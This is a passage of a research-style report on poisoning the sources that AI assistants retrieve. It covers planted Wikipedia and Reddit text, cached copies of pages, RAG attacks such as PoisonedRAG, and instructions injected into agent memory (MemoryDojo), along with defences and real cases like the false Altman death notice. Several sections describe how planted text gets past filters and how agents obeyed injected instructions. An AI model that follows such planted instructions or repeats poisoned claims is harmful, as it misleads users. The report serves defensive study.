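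Much better measurements now exist for AI assistants. From September to November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026) put unguessable codes on web pages and asked assistants about them through the APIs that companies sell to developers. They then changed the pages and asked again, while recording every request that reached their servers. If an assistant correctly answered a question about a code it hadn't mentioned before, and no new request had arrived, the company had kept a copy of the page.

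Every 45 minutes for about three days, the researchers also asked each service for the current values of eight public counters, such as the number of the latest block in a cryptocurrency's records. The counters only go up, so the researchers could tell from each answer how far behind the copy was.

| Company | Time before it fetched a test page again | Typical delay on public counters |
|---|---|---|
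| OpenAI | About 30 to 40 minutes | About 1 hour |
| xAI | 32 to 33 hours | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | More than 3 days | About 11 hours |
| Google | Fetched it every time | Almost none |

The figure for Google's test pages comes from a single short check on an older model. According to Google's documentation, the tool reads a page from Google's index if it is there and fetches it live if not. The test pages were too new to be in the index. For xAI and Anthropic, the delays on public counters are shorter than the test pages suggest, so both may refresh established addresses sooner than new ones.

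Even after OpenAI's software had collected the updated page, about 60 percent of its answers still gave the old content. The researchers could only guess why. If this also happens on ordinary websites, a server log showing that a company has collected the corrected page is weak evidence that its assistant uses the correction.

Suppose someone had asked each of these assistants about the Harl Bridge article at 09:20 on Monday, while the false sentence was up. Going by the test-page figures, OpenAI would have fetched the article again by about ten o'clock, soon after the revert. xAI would have kept the false version until Tuesday evening. Anthropic would still have had it on Wednesday, when the driver asked whether a lorry could cross.

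The driver could have received it even if someone else had asked the first question. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used a page fetched for one customer to answer another. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat did this every time and Grok sometimes, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for each question. The tests used two new websites, so the companies may treat Wikipedia differently. Because the questions named the exact page, the results don't cover the indexes that assistants search when a user gives no address.

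Publishers have little influence over how long these copies last. A website can attach an instruction called Cache-Control to each page to specify how long others may reuse a copy. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings, and none changed how OpenAI or xAI behaved. The settings made no difference with Anthropic either until mid-October 2026, when it began to fetch the researchers' pages again if they carried the strictest setting, "no-store". It did not consistently fetch a public counter again under the same setting.

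The companies also cached errors. After the researchers repaired a page that had returned an error, Anthropic's tool kept reporting the error for as long as they tested, up to about 11 hours. If a website takes down a poisoned page to clean it, assistants could therefore treat the page as missing for hours after the clean version is back.

Of the services tested, only Anthropic's developer interface reported when it had fetched a page and let developers request a fresh copy. None showed ordinary users how old the text behind an answer was.

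## Laboratory tests of retrieval from poisoned sources

In laboratory tests, researchers plant text where a retrieval system will find it, ask a question and check whether the answer changes. It often does, in some tests nearly every time. But nobody removes the planted text, so these tests provide little evidence about how long such text survives.

### Inserted passages in a fixed store

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, designed the attack that many later studies use for comparison. They had a language model invent a wrong answer to each of 100 factual questions, then added five texts supporting each wrong answer to a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. The system retrieved five texts per question and, with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, gave the invented answer 97 percent of the time.

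For the attack to work, the retriever has to pick the planted text, and the text has to lead the model to the wrong answer. Planted texts that only matched the question made up all of the retrieved texts but produced the wrong answer just 3 percent of the time. Texts written only to support the wrong answer made up 48 percent of the retrieved texts and produced the wrong answer 69 percent of the time.

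Much of the 97 percent success rate comes from inserting as many poisoned texts as the system retrieves. About 96 percent of the retrieved texts were malicious. Success fell when the system retrieved more than five texts, because the additional ones were genuine. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was still 41 percent with 50 texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when poisoned texts outnumber those containing the correct answer. The two findings are compatible, since most of the 50 texts may not contain the answer.

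Zou and colleagues assumed that an attacker could add the texts, citing Carlini and colleagues' 6.5 percent estimate for the success of edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot. If an attacker made five such edits, each with an independent 6.5 percent chance of success, an average of about 0.33 would get in, and there would be a 71 percent chance that none did. An attacker could improve these odds by trying again or by writing falsehoods that patrollers miss, but assuming that all five texts are in the store is generous to the attacker.

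Later attacks need only one poisoned text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61 to 91 percent. The highest rates came from a store with only 115 to 127 genuine passages, and the lowest from one with 9,139. The questions also differed, so store size may not fully explain the gap. Lu and colleagues say their study does not cover whether a real system would let an attacker add the poisoned text.

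In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) found that a single planted document changed 59.8 percent of answers when the store held 100,000 passages and 41.5 percent when it held 21 million. Qian also retested the PoisonedRAG method, using one text per question and a language model to judge whether the answer endorsed the false claim. The method succeeded 48 percent of the time, about half the original figure.

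Correct documents also make poisoning less successful. In *MIRAGE* (2025), attack success fell steadily as the number of correct documents rose from one to five, although the single poisoned document remained effective.

### Adding text to pages that agents already use

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech studied a more realistic way for planted text to reach a model. They looked for editable pages that three research agents were already retrieving, instead of adding documents to a store. Their 176 questions fell into 11 clusters, each made up of variations on one topic, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding a good brunch. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had an editable page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

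For each agent and cluster of questions, the researchers chose the editable page that had come up most often and wrote a text of about 13 words promoting something that did not exist, such as an invented restaurant. Whenever a search returned the page, their software added the text to the end of the search snippet before the agent saw it, leaving the live web unchanged. The researchers held back a fifth of each cluster's questions when they generated the text, so it was not written to fit every question.

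| Agent | Runs that retrieved the planted text | Mentions, among those runs | Mentions, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Co-STORM retrieved the text in 60.6 percent of runs and mentioned the invented item in 50.6 percent of those, so about three in ten of all its reports (30.7 percent) mentioned the item. Across the range of results, 22 to 37 percent of all reports mentioned it. Among runs that retrieved the text, the share was 38 to 51 percent, which the paper's abstract incorrectly describes as the share of generated reports that cite the text.

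When STORM retrieved the planted text, it always mentioned the invented roadside assistance service but never the invented cryptocurrency. Poisoning three pages per cluster instead of one raised the overall mention rate to between 33 and 46 percent.

Thirteen added words can easily stand out in a short snippet, so the researchers also tested full Reddit threads. They added about 130 words to the end of each of three threads. The planted text made up 0.5 to 3.9 percent of everything the agent retrieved. Agents that retrieved the planted text still mentioned the item 30 to 53 percent of the time.

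After moderators reported attempts to influence chatbots through subreddits about supplements, the researchers ran another test with 460 questions adapted from such subreddits. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 questions and mentioned a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10 percent. When it retrieved the text, it mentioned a nonexistent compound 46.5 percent of the time, close to its rate in the main test. The overall rate was lower than in the main test mainly because these more varied questions led to the poisoned pages less often.

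All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. Newer models may be more sceptical, but the evidence is mixed. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, including Google's Gemini Deep Research, with documents written to support false conclusions, and found that agents could still adopt those conclusions. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

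Zhang and colleagues could not insert text into commercial agents' searches, so they counted the sources the agents cited instead. Editable platforms supplied 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1 percent), but only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4 percent). OpenAI's agent may have retrieved few such pages, or read them without citing them. Tests of other deployed assistants provide more direct evidence about commercial systems.

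### Filtering suspicious pages and passages

The simplest defence is to exclude user-generated content. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms that host it, the average number of pages Co-STORM retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. Another model's average rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still considered the loss of quality a real drawback, because these ratings mostly reflect how well a report is written and may miss the value of first-hand experience. However, the measured loss is small and may be worth accepting for many questions. Blocking these platforms would not protect against poisoned content on editable sites missing from the list or on hacked pages elsewhere.

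Filters that remove strange text can make the problem worse. They commonly use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, because early attacks produced garbled passages with high perplexity. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 poisoned snippets with 300 ordinary ones and found that the poisoned snippets had lower perplexity, because people on forums write less smoothly than a language model does. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would therefore discard genuine posts first. Removing low-perplexity text instead wouldn't help much, because in a pair of one poisoned and one ordinary snippet, the more fluent one would be the poisoned one only about two-thirds of the time.

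The researchers also looked for signs of poisoning in the finished reports by comparing each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. The average similarity for Co-STORM was 0.86, compared with 0.72 between clean reports on different questions in the same cluster. This makes the poisoned reports look normal, but the comparison favors the attacker because two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a better baseline. In practice, a defender would have no clean report to compare against.

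*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) presents a benchmark with clean and poisoned versions of the same web environment, and examines whether an agent questions a false claim before basing a recommendation on it.

Many published filters score much better than Zhang and colleagues' results would suggest. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) attribute those scores to the test material. PoisonedRAG's texts repeat the question they target, which makes them easy to recognise. Kumar and Sahaym tested ten filters that check one document at a time and found that near-perfect performance depended on this kind of giveaway. Without it, a filter could still rank poisoned documents as more suspicious than genuine ones, but the threshold that a deployed filter has to apply no longer separated them.

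Mohanty and colleagues found the same weakness in a defence of their own. Their system screened documents on arrival, gave more weight to trusted ones and had models from three companies agree on an answer. It cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79 to 1 percent. The researchers then changed only the formatting of the poisoned documents, and all 500 passed the screening. The attack's success rate rose to 62 percent, compared with 56 percent for a system without a defence.

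### Comparing several sources

Other defences use voting to limit the effect of poisoned text that has been retrieved. Qian tested one in which the model answers from each retrieved passage separately and the most common answer is chosen. This reduced the attack's success rate from 57.5 to 38.2 percent with five passages, and to 31.4 percent with ten. One poisoned passage can still win the vote against four good ones if those four lack the answer or support different answers. Adding two changes to how the system retrieved and ranked passages reduced the success rate to 21.3 percent, but answers took 11 times as long.

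*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of retrieved texts instead of single ones. The system retrieves eight texts, forms every possible group of three, and represents each group as a point in an embedding space. It then finds where more than half of the points lie close together, and the model answers from the group at the centre. In one test with 20 percent of the retrieved texts poisoned, this method reduced the attack success rate from 46 to 1 percent. With the method in place, the rate never exceeded 9 percent in any test.

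The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of poisoned text. If a system retrieves *K* texts, *ε* of them are poisoned and each group has *n* texts, the condition is:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose *n* texts from *K*. For groups of three, this gives:

| Texts retrieved | Poisoned texts | Clean groups | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
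| 8 | 1 | 35 of 56 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 | 20 of 56 | No |
| 12 | 2 | 120 of 220 | Yes |
| 12 | 3 | 84 of 220 | No |

Retrieving four more texts therefore protects against only one more poisoned text. Twenty percent of eight is 1.6, so the main experiments were already near the limit. The defence can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. One model's accuracy fell from 55 to 49 percent on a set of questions that require combining several facts.

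*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins with a separate answer from each document. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked search results. Shen and colleagues prove that this method very probably excludes all poisoned documents if no more than a fifth are poisoned, the system retrieves enough documents, and the contradiction checker makes few errors. With a perfect checker, the limit rises to just under half. The checker they used was right about 91 percent of the time on a standard test and 70 percent on a deliberately difficult one.

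This approach assumes that attackers have more trouble poisoning high-ranked pages. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who builds a new website, but one who comments on a popular Reddit thread can benefit from the thread's existing rank. Zhang and colleagues chose their target pages because searches kept returning them. A contradiction checker may also miss poisoned recommendations, because an agent can praise an invented restaurant alongside three real ones without any of the recommendations contradicting another.

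Agreement can be misleading even when the share of poisoned text is fairly small. Mohanty and colleagues expected their later layers to work as long as less than half of the retrieved texts were poisoned, but on one of three collections the limit was 21 percent. When poisoned text dominated, the three companies' models agreed 96 percent of the time, and the attack succeeded in almost 99 percent of cases. All three models were given the same passages, so using different models did not provide independent evidence.

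The passages may not be independent either. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) uses six differently worded passages that support the same false answer. A duplicate filter would have trouble linking them, and together they can fill most of the ten retrieved places. The attack's success rate doesn't capture all the damage, because between 47 and 66 percent of outputs were refusals or answers that matched neither the truth nor the attacker's claim.

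A defence that counts passages is therefore weaker than one that counts independent sources. Six passages from one account should count as one source, but a retrieval index may not record who wrote them.

### Would reviewers let the text through?

Qian also ran a small test of whether planted text could get past Wikipedia's reviewers. Three volunteers with experience editing Wikipedia read 150 passages formatted as Wikipedia paragraphs, 50 from each of three attack methods, and judged whether each was likely to survive new-page patrol. They expected 78 percent of the SilentRetrieval passages to survive, compared with 34 percent for PoisonedRAG and 12 percent for an older method that produces disjointed text.

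Qian warns that the sample was small, that the volunteers may not resemble active patrollers, and that the test left out the account, the edit history, the surrounding page and any later moderation. The result is evidence about how plausible a passage looks, and Qian does not present it as a measure of success on Wikipedia. With only 50 passages, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 65 to 87 percent.

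For comparison, Wikipedia patrollers in the study by Kumar, West and Leskovec let through about one in six of the hoax articles that editors eventually exposed. The count leaves out hoaxes that nobody has exposed, and fluent machine-written passages may get past patrollers more often than those hoaxes did. But patrollers could see who had created a page and whether it had references, and volunteers who read a passage on its own cannot use most of that information.

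Planted text that passes an initial review could still be removed in the following weeks. None of these experiments, including Zhang and colleagues' study, measured how long such text would last on a real platform.

### Adjusting the laboratory rates for survival

A survival curve could supply the missing factor. Let *m* be the mention rate when the text is always present, and S(t) the share of planted texts still up after time *t*. For an agent that reads the live page, the expected mention rate at time *t* is:

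m × S(t)

Nobody has published a suitable curve for Reddit, so the following figures use Wikipedia data and only illustrate the size of the adjustment. They start from Co-STORM's rate of 30.7 percent.

| Survival assumption | Share still up | Adjusted mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, with no removal | 100% | 31% |
| Magnus's invented claims, after two days | 64% | 20% |
| Reverted edits in Carlini and colleagues' data, after one hour | 32% | 10% |
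| The same edits, after one day | 10% | 3% |

The same laboratory result could therefore mean one report in five or one in 33, depending on whether the planted text is more like Magnus's claims or ordinary vandalism. Text written to sound like a normal contribution is probably closer to Magnus's claims. But Magnus stopped after two days, so we can't tell from his data how quickly the rate would fall after that.

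The formula also assumes that survival is unrelated to the chance of retrieval or mention. Popular threads may have more active moderators, who would remove planted text sooner from the pages that agents retrieve most often. But text that fits naturally into a discussion may be more likely both to get past a moderator and to influence a model.

An agent that reads search snippets depends on the search engine's copy, so planted text takes effect later and may remain after its removal. If the engine copies pages at times unrelated to the post and processes removals promptly, the average time in the index still equals the average survival time *L*. With *q* relevant questions a day, the expected number of affected answers is:

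q × m × L

At 100 questions a day and Co-STORM's mention rate, a post that lasts 2.5 hours would affect about three answers, one that lasts three days would affect 92, and one that lasts 90 days would affect more than 2,700.

Faster removal becomes more valuable when a system also compares sources. Suppose that the defence can withstand one poisoned text but not two. In the earlier example of a campaign that keeps posting, the chance of having at least two posts up at once falls faster than the chance of having one:

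| Average number of posts up | At least one up | At least two up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 44% |
| 0.04 | 4% | Under 0.1% |

The survival time in the second row is half that in the first. With this change, the campaign loses less than a fifth of its time if a single post can mislead the system, and almost half if two posts are needed. As before, the calculation assumes that moderators find each post separately.

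### Retrieved text in an agent's memory

An agent may keep a copy of planted text even after the text is removed from both the source and the index. Many agents now have a memory system that saves notes from one session and retrieves them in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) used 155 series of tasks to test how such notes spread malicious text. The agent did each task, such as handling email or making payments, in a new session. The researchers inserted a malicious instruction only once, in the result of a tool call.

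In 93 of the series, all the tasks came from one field, such as banking. The five memory systems retrieved a basic version of the instruction in 33 to 90 percent of later tasks, and the agent carried it out in 8 to 21 percent. The systems differed in what they saved and returned. Graphiti had the lowest retrieval rate. It stored the original session but returned only short facts extracted from it, which sometimes left out the instruction.

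Memory systems also made new copies of the instruction. In about 40 percent of the tasks where one system, A-MEM, retrieved the instruction, it retrieved at least one note that it had written or altered after the original session. Deleting the first poisoned note would not have removed these later ones.

The effect generally weakened as other notes accumulated. In longer series of up to 60 tasks from several fields, the agent followed the instruction less often over time with four of the five systems. The exception was Letta, which shows the agent a block of core notes in every session. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent followed the instruction in only 0 to 5 percent of later tasks, and never with Letta.

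Yang and colleagues planted instructions, so the rates at which the agent obeyed them don't apply directly to false facts. The retrieval rates are more relevant, since a memory system could save a false sentence in much the same way. If the driver's assistant had noted that the Harl Bridge was closed to lorries, reverting the Wikipedia article would not have changed that note. The assistant could still use the note to plan a route months later without reopening the article.

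## What has been observed in deployed search and AI assistants

Observing public search engines and chatbots avoids the main weakness of the laboratory tests, because these systems draw on pages with real moderators through indexes that companies keep updating. However, outsiders usually see only the answers, not the stored copies of pages used to produce them. In the case with the best timing data so far, the wrong answer did not come from a language model.

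### The false death notice of Sam Altman

On 12 August 2026, people who searched Google for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saw a false notice that he had died that day. Someone had added the claim to his Wikipedia article that morning. According to the blogger onyxdigital, in *The correction runs on a different clock*, the edit described an assassination in Seattle, changed the article's opening paragraph to the past tense and added a date of death to its box of facts.

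| Time on 12 August (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:47 | An editor adds the false death to Wikipedia |
| 10:29 | A volunteer corrects the article |
| 12:39 | Someone adds the date of death again, and editors remove it within minutes |
| About 16:07 | Google announces on X that the false date no longer appears |

Wikipedia's software flagged the first edit as a possible unreferenced claim about a living person but did not block it, and the edit stood for 42 minutes. Kolbe, Bri and colleagues (2026) also report in *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* that several temporary accounts briefly repeated the claim soon after the first revert. Other edits that day called Altman a dropout and changed his surname. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman 'Declared Dead' for 43 Minutes*, the Wikimedia Foundation said that volunteers had reverted the bad edits in 1 to 43 minutes. They also restricted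 editing of the page to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits.

The available timestamps don't show exactly when Google Search started or stopped displaying the false date of death for Sam Altman, but they limit how long it could have been up. *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (McNeal, 2026) links to the X post in which Google announced the correction. The post's ID encodes the time of posting, about 16:07 UTC. If the date came from Wikipedia, it can't have reached Google before 09:47, so Google displayed it for at most 6 hours 20 minutes in total and at most 5 hours 38 minutes after the first revert. If Google instead picked up the 12:39 version, it displayed the date for less than three and a half hours.

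Google said only that vandalism of public information sources can affect what appears in Search, and did not name Wikipedia. CzechCrunch's *Sam Altman je mrtvý, byl zavražděn, hlásal Google* points out that the timing alone doesn't prove where the date came from, because Google combines data from hundreds of websites and licensed databases. Wikipedia is still by far the most likely source, whether Google copied the date directly or through another site.

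The notice appeared in a knowledge panel, a box of facts that Google shows with its search results. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* explains that software assembles these panels from the Knowledge Graph, Google's structured database, and that the notice was not an AI Overview. The OECD's public register of AI incidents nevertheless lists the case, as *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026). onyxdigital had not established that any language model repeated the false claim after Wikipedia's editors removed it. The case is good evidence that a short-lived edit can reach a search company's database within hours, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot would have repeated the claim. A simple check might have stopped the notice, since the panel gave Altman a date of death and also described him as the current head of OpenAI.

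Google's copy was short-lived compared with older ones. In 2005, a false biography linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed on Wikipedia from May to September, and according to onyxdigital, two sites that copied Wikipedia kept it for another three weeks. In Altman's case, screenshots also spread quickly and users alerted Google, an advantage most people lack. A false date of death for someone few people search for could stay up until the software next updated the panel, perhaps without anyone recording it.

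Reports of such cases can also be wrong. According to news coverage, vandals changed a second AI executive's Wikipedia article the next day, with the same effect on Google. onyxdigital read six months of edits to that article and found none that falsely reported the executive's death.

### An invented hot-dog champion

In the best-known test of chatbots, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes in February 2026 writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website, where nobody was going to correct it. The article ranked him first, based on a South Dakota championship that never took place. Germain explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site doesn't get much traffic. Within 24 hours of the article's publication, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating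 the ranking.

Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Claude may have treated the page as unreliable, but Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* raises the possibility that Claude had not yet picked up the page. The claim would be missing from its answer in either case, so telling the two apart would require knowing whether Claude's search had returned the page.

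The other chatbots sometimes noted that the ranking might be a joke. According to Futurism, Germain then added a line to the article saying that it was not satire. This seemed to stop the chatbots from adding that caveat, even though the line came from the same unreliable author as the ranking.

It is harder to say how long the false answers lasted. The Donut's newsletter item *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (24 February 2026) reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. But when Gizmodo asked which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, it got an AI Overview stating that no prominent ones were known for it. ChatGPT's answer now attributed the claim to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's article. None of these checks shows the day an answer changed, and the questions were worded differently, which can itself change the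 answer.

Germain had also planted a second article, about traffic police who were supposedly good at hula-hooping. In the Scientific American interview, broadcast in early March, the presenter searched for it and read out an AI Overview that still presented two of Germain's invented officers as real. Google had therefore not fixed the general weakness by then, whether or not the hot-dog claim still appeared.

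The hot-dog answers may have changed for reasons that would not apply to an ordinary falsehood. Germain had contacted Google and OpenAI, whose staff could have fixed his specific example. News coverage also gave the assistants many new pages saying that the championship was invented. A company that plants a flattering claim about its own product will not report it or publish a correction.

The publicity also seems to have made the original claim harder to replace. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article about a later contest in which she came first, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain. Germain thought this was mainly because his BBC article and several blogs had repeated his ranking, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, a planted page is much less effective once other pages cover the same subject, and an article debunking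 a claim can make chatbots more likely to repeat it.

Gizmodo and Futurism describe other examples from Germain's investigation. AI answers repeated a cannabis company's claim that its gummies had no side effects, and took recommendations for hair-transplant clinics in Turkey from paid press releases. These examples matter more than the hot-dog answer because people look for such advice. Gizmodo found that Google's data on searches for hot-dog-eating journalists showed a flat line, so almost nobody except other reporters is likely to have seen that answer.

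### Google's policy change

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policies, which now count as spam any attempt to deceive users or manipulate its systems, including Google's generative AI responses. A site that breaks the policies can lose its ranking or disappear from Search. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* links the change to the BBC investigation, but Google said it was only clarifying rules it already enforced. PPC Land (2026) also reports that the update introduced no new rules. The new wording alone is therefore no reason to expect planted pages to disappear sooner.

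According to *AI-чатботи легко обманути*, a Ukrainian news report from 24tv.ua, researchers successfully repeated similar manipulations after the change, using other invented facts. The report gives no details of these tests, so they add little to the evidence from the hula-hooping article. In October 2026, Google's search spokesman, John Mueller, warned websites against spam tactics because Google's systems would eventually catch up with them, according to Schwartz (2026) in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*. He did not suggest that the problem was already solved.

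Lily Ray, the search consultant who had tipped off Germain, found a 38 percent fall in AI Overviews' citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first, according to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026). More than three-fifths of the citations remain, and the policy may not have caused the fall, since Google can change its ranking software at any time without changing its rules.

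Penalising a website works best when the whole site belongs to the spammer. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) uses the study by Zhang and colleagues to explain why enforcement at the source is difficult. If the planted text is one comment in a popular Reddit thread, Google can't demote the site without also demoting everything else on it, so it has to find the comment or leave it to moderators.

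How much this matters depends on how often AI answers rely on pages that strangers can change. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) classified the publishers that AI search systems cited according to how hard it would be for an attacker to publish there. They call this difficulty the content-injection barrier. For example, normally only a political party can publish on its own website, but anyone can post on a forum. In answers about US politics, official party websites made up about 25 to 45 percent of citations.

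Some of the other 55 to 75 percent are also hard to alter, because a stranger cannot easily publish in a national newspaper. Mochizuki and colleagues did find that the systems frequently cited sources with low barriers, but the answers tended to reflect the content of those sources poorly. Ray's count of self-ranking lists fits this pattern, since 83 percent of the AI answers that used such a list left out the company that published it. Citation counts alone therefore overstate a planted page's influence.

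Planted text can nonetheless reach the answers of live systems. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes tests on ten AI search platforms. Citations were concentrated on a limited number of websites, many of which let ordinary account holders publish. The researchers posted content on websites that the platforms tended to cite, and some of it entered both the citations and the text of answers. They also paid one company that sells visibility in AI answers. The result suggested that this route could be sold as a service, though a single purchase isn't enough to show how reliable such services are. The researchers recommend that defenders track citation latency, the delay between publication and citation. A long delay would give moderators a chance to act before the content is cited, but for Germain's article the delay was less than a day.

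### Audits with false claims already in circulation

Auditors can avoid planting false content themselves by asking about falsehoods that others have already spread. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an audit that the US broadcaster ran in mid-July with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

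NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it rejected the claim at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its sources somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. By this standard, the chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that Meta AI had found no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after the first paragraph could have believed the story. NPR did not count the answer as a success.

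The short AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Overall, they rejected false stories more often than not, but Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to, while Google's AI Overviews usually succeeded. NPR also compared AI answers with ordinary search results. It counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This test is lenient because a user might still click on a link that repeats it. Even so, chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than search pages did, while AI summaries did so more often.

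Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links. The first objection is correct but applies to any audit of this kind, because an auditor would have to ask an enormous number of ordinary questions to find a few that touched on planted claims. The result therefore shows how often questions about known falsehoods get bad answers, not how often questions in general do.

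The audit also used only 30 questions, so any one chatbot's success rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points, and the two questions about each story are not independent.

Chatbots did better in NewsGuard's 2026 audit than in its August 2025 one, but most of the difference could come from the choice of chatbots. In the 2025 audit, ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of their answers on average, according to Euronews (2025), compared with a failure rate of about 25 percent in 2026. The earlier audit included weaker performers that the later one left out, such as Perplexity, at 46 percent. Euronews gives 2025 rates for five of the six chatbots in the later audit: 40 percent each for ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot, about 35 for Copilot, 17 for Gemini and 10 for Claude, an average of about 28 percent. The two audits also used different questions and perhaps different standards.

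A study by Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, bears more directly on how long false answers last. The charity asked several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok and versions of Gemini, neutral questions about false claims and fake images circulating online, before and after publishing its own fact checks. Multiple models gave false answers at both stages.

Errors before the fact check are unsurprising, because the assistants may have had little accurate text to find. The later errors show that even a professional fact-checker's correction did not reliably correct the answers. The system may not have copied the new page yet, may have ranked it below the false ones, or may have retrieved it and still answered incorrectly. The comparison also can't show how much the fact checks helped, because other news coverage and model updates could have changed the answers in the meantime.

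### One source or many

The BBC test and the NPR audit covered different situations, which may explain why their results seem opposite. Germain chose a subject that no other page covered, so the search had nothing else to return. NPR's stories were about current events, and NewsGuard had written a fact check of every one. Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that propagandists exploit gaps in online information. Similarly, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a working paper of his had found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse.

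This explanation also fits Notopoulos's failure to displace Germain and the laboratory finding that correct documents make poisoning less successful. It is consistent with work described in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, in which giving chatbots well-chosen evidence improved their fact-checking more than giving them advanced reasoning or web search.

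But good sources do not guarantee a good answer. In June 2026, according to onyxdigital, DuckDuckGo's AI answers stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The system had combined a deliberate hoax on Reddit, a fake local news site and a real report of a rabies death in Ohio. Accurate pages about whether a sitting president is alive are easy to find, so the system must have failed either to retrieve them or to give them enough weight. Bing's poor results in the NPR audit also show that the product matters as well as the sources, since Copilot comes from the same company and answered the same questions.

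Neither kind of test can give an overall rate for planted claims, because that rate depends on how many of the claims face no competition, which nobody has measured. Suppose assistants repeat 90 percent of planted claims that face no competition (an invented figure) and 25 percent of those that good sources contradict (the rate in the NPR audit). They would then repeat about 32 percent of all planted claims if one in ten faced no competition, and about 58 percent if half did. Someone who plants a claim can also choose a subject on which it is more likely to face no competition.

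Planted content on an obscure subject, such as the invented fortress of Amberlisihar, may last longer and have no competing sources. Reverting a false sentence does not create a page that contradicts it. If an index still holds the old copy of the Harl Bridge article, that copy may remain the only detailed answer an assistant can find.

Reporting false answers to the companies can also change the results. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said that some of its answers had already changed. Repeating those questions now would test the response to a journalist's complaint. To measure how long false answers last when nobody reports them, researchers would have to ask the same questions at regular intervals and tell the companies only afterwards, which would leave users with answers that the researchers knew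 to be false.
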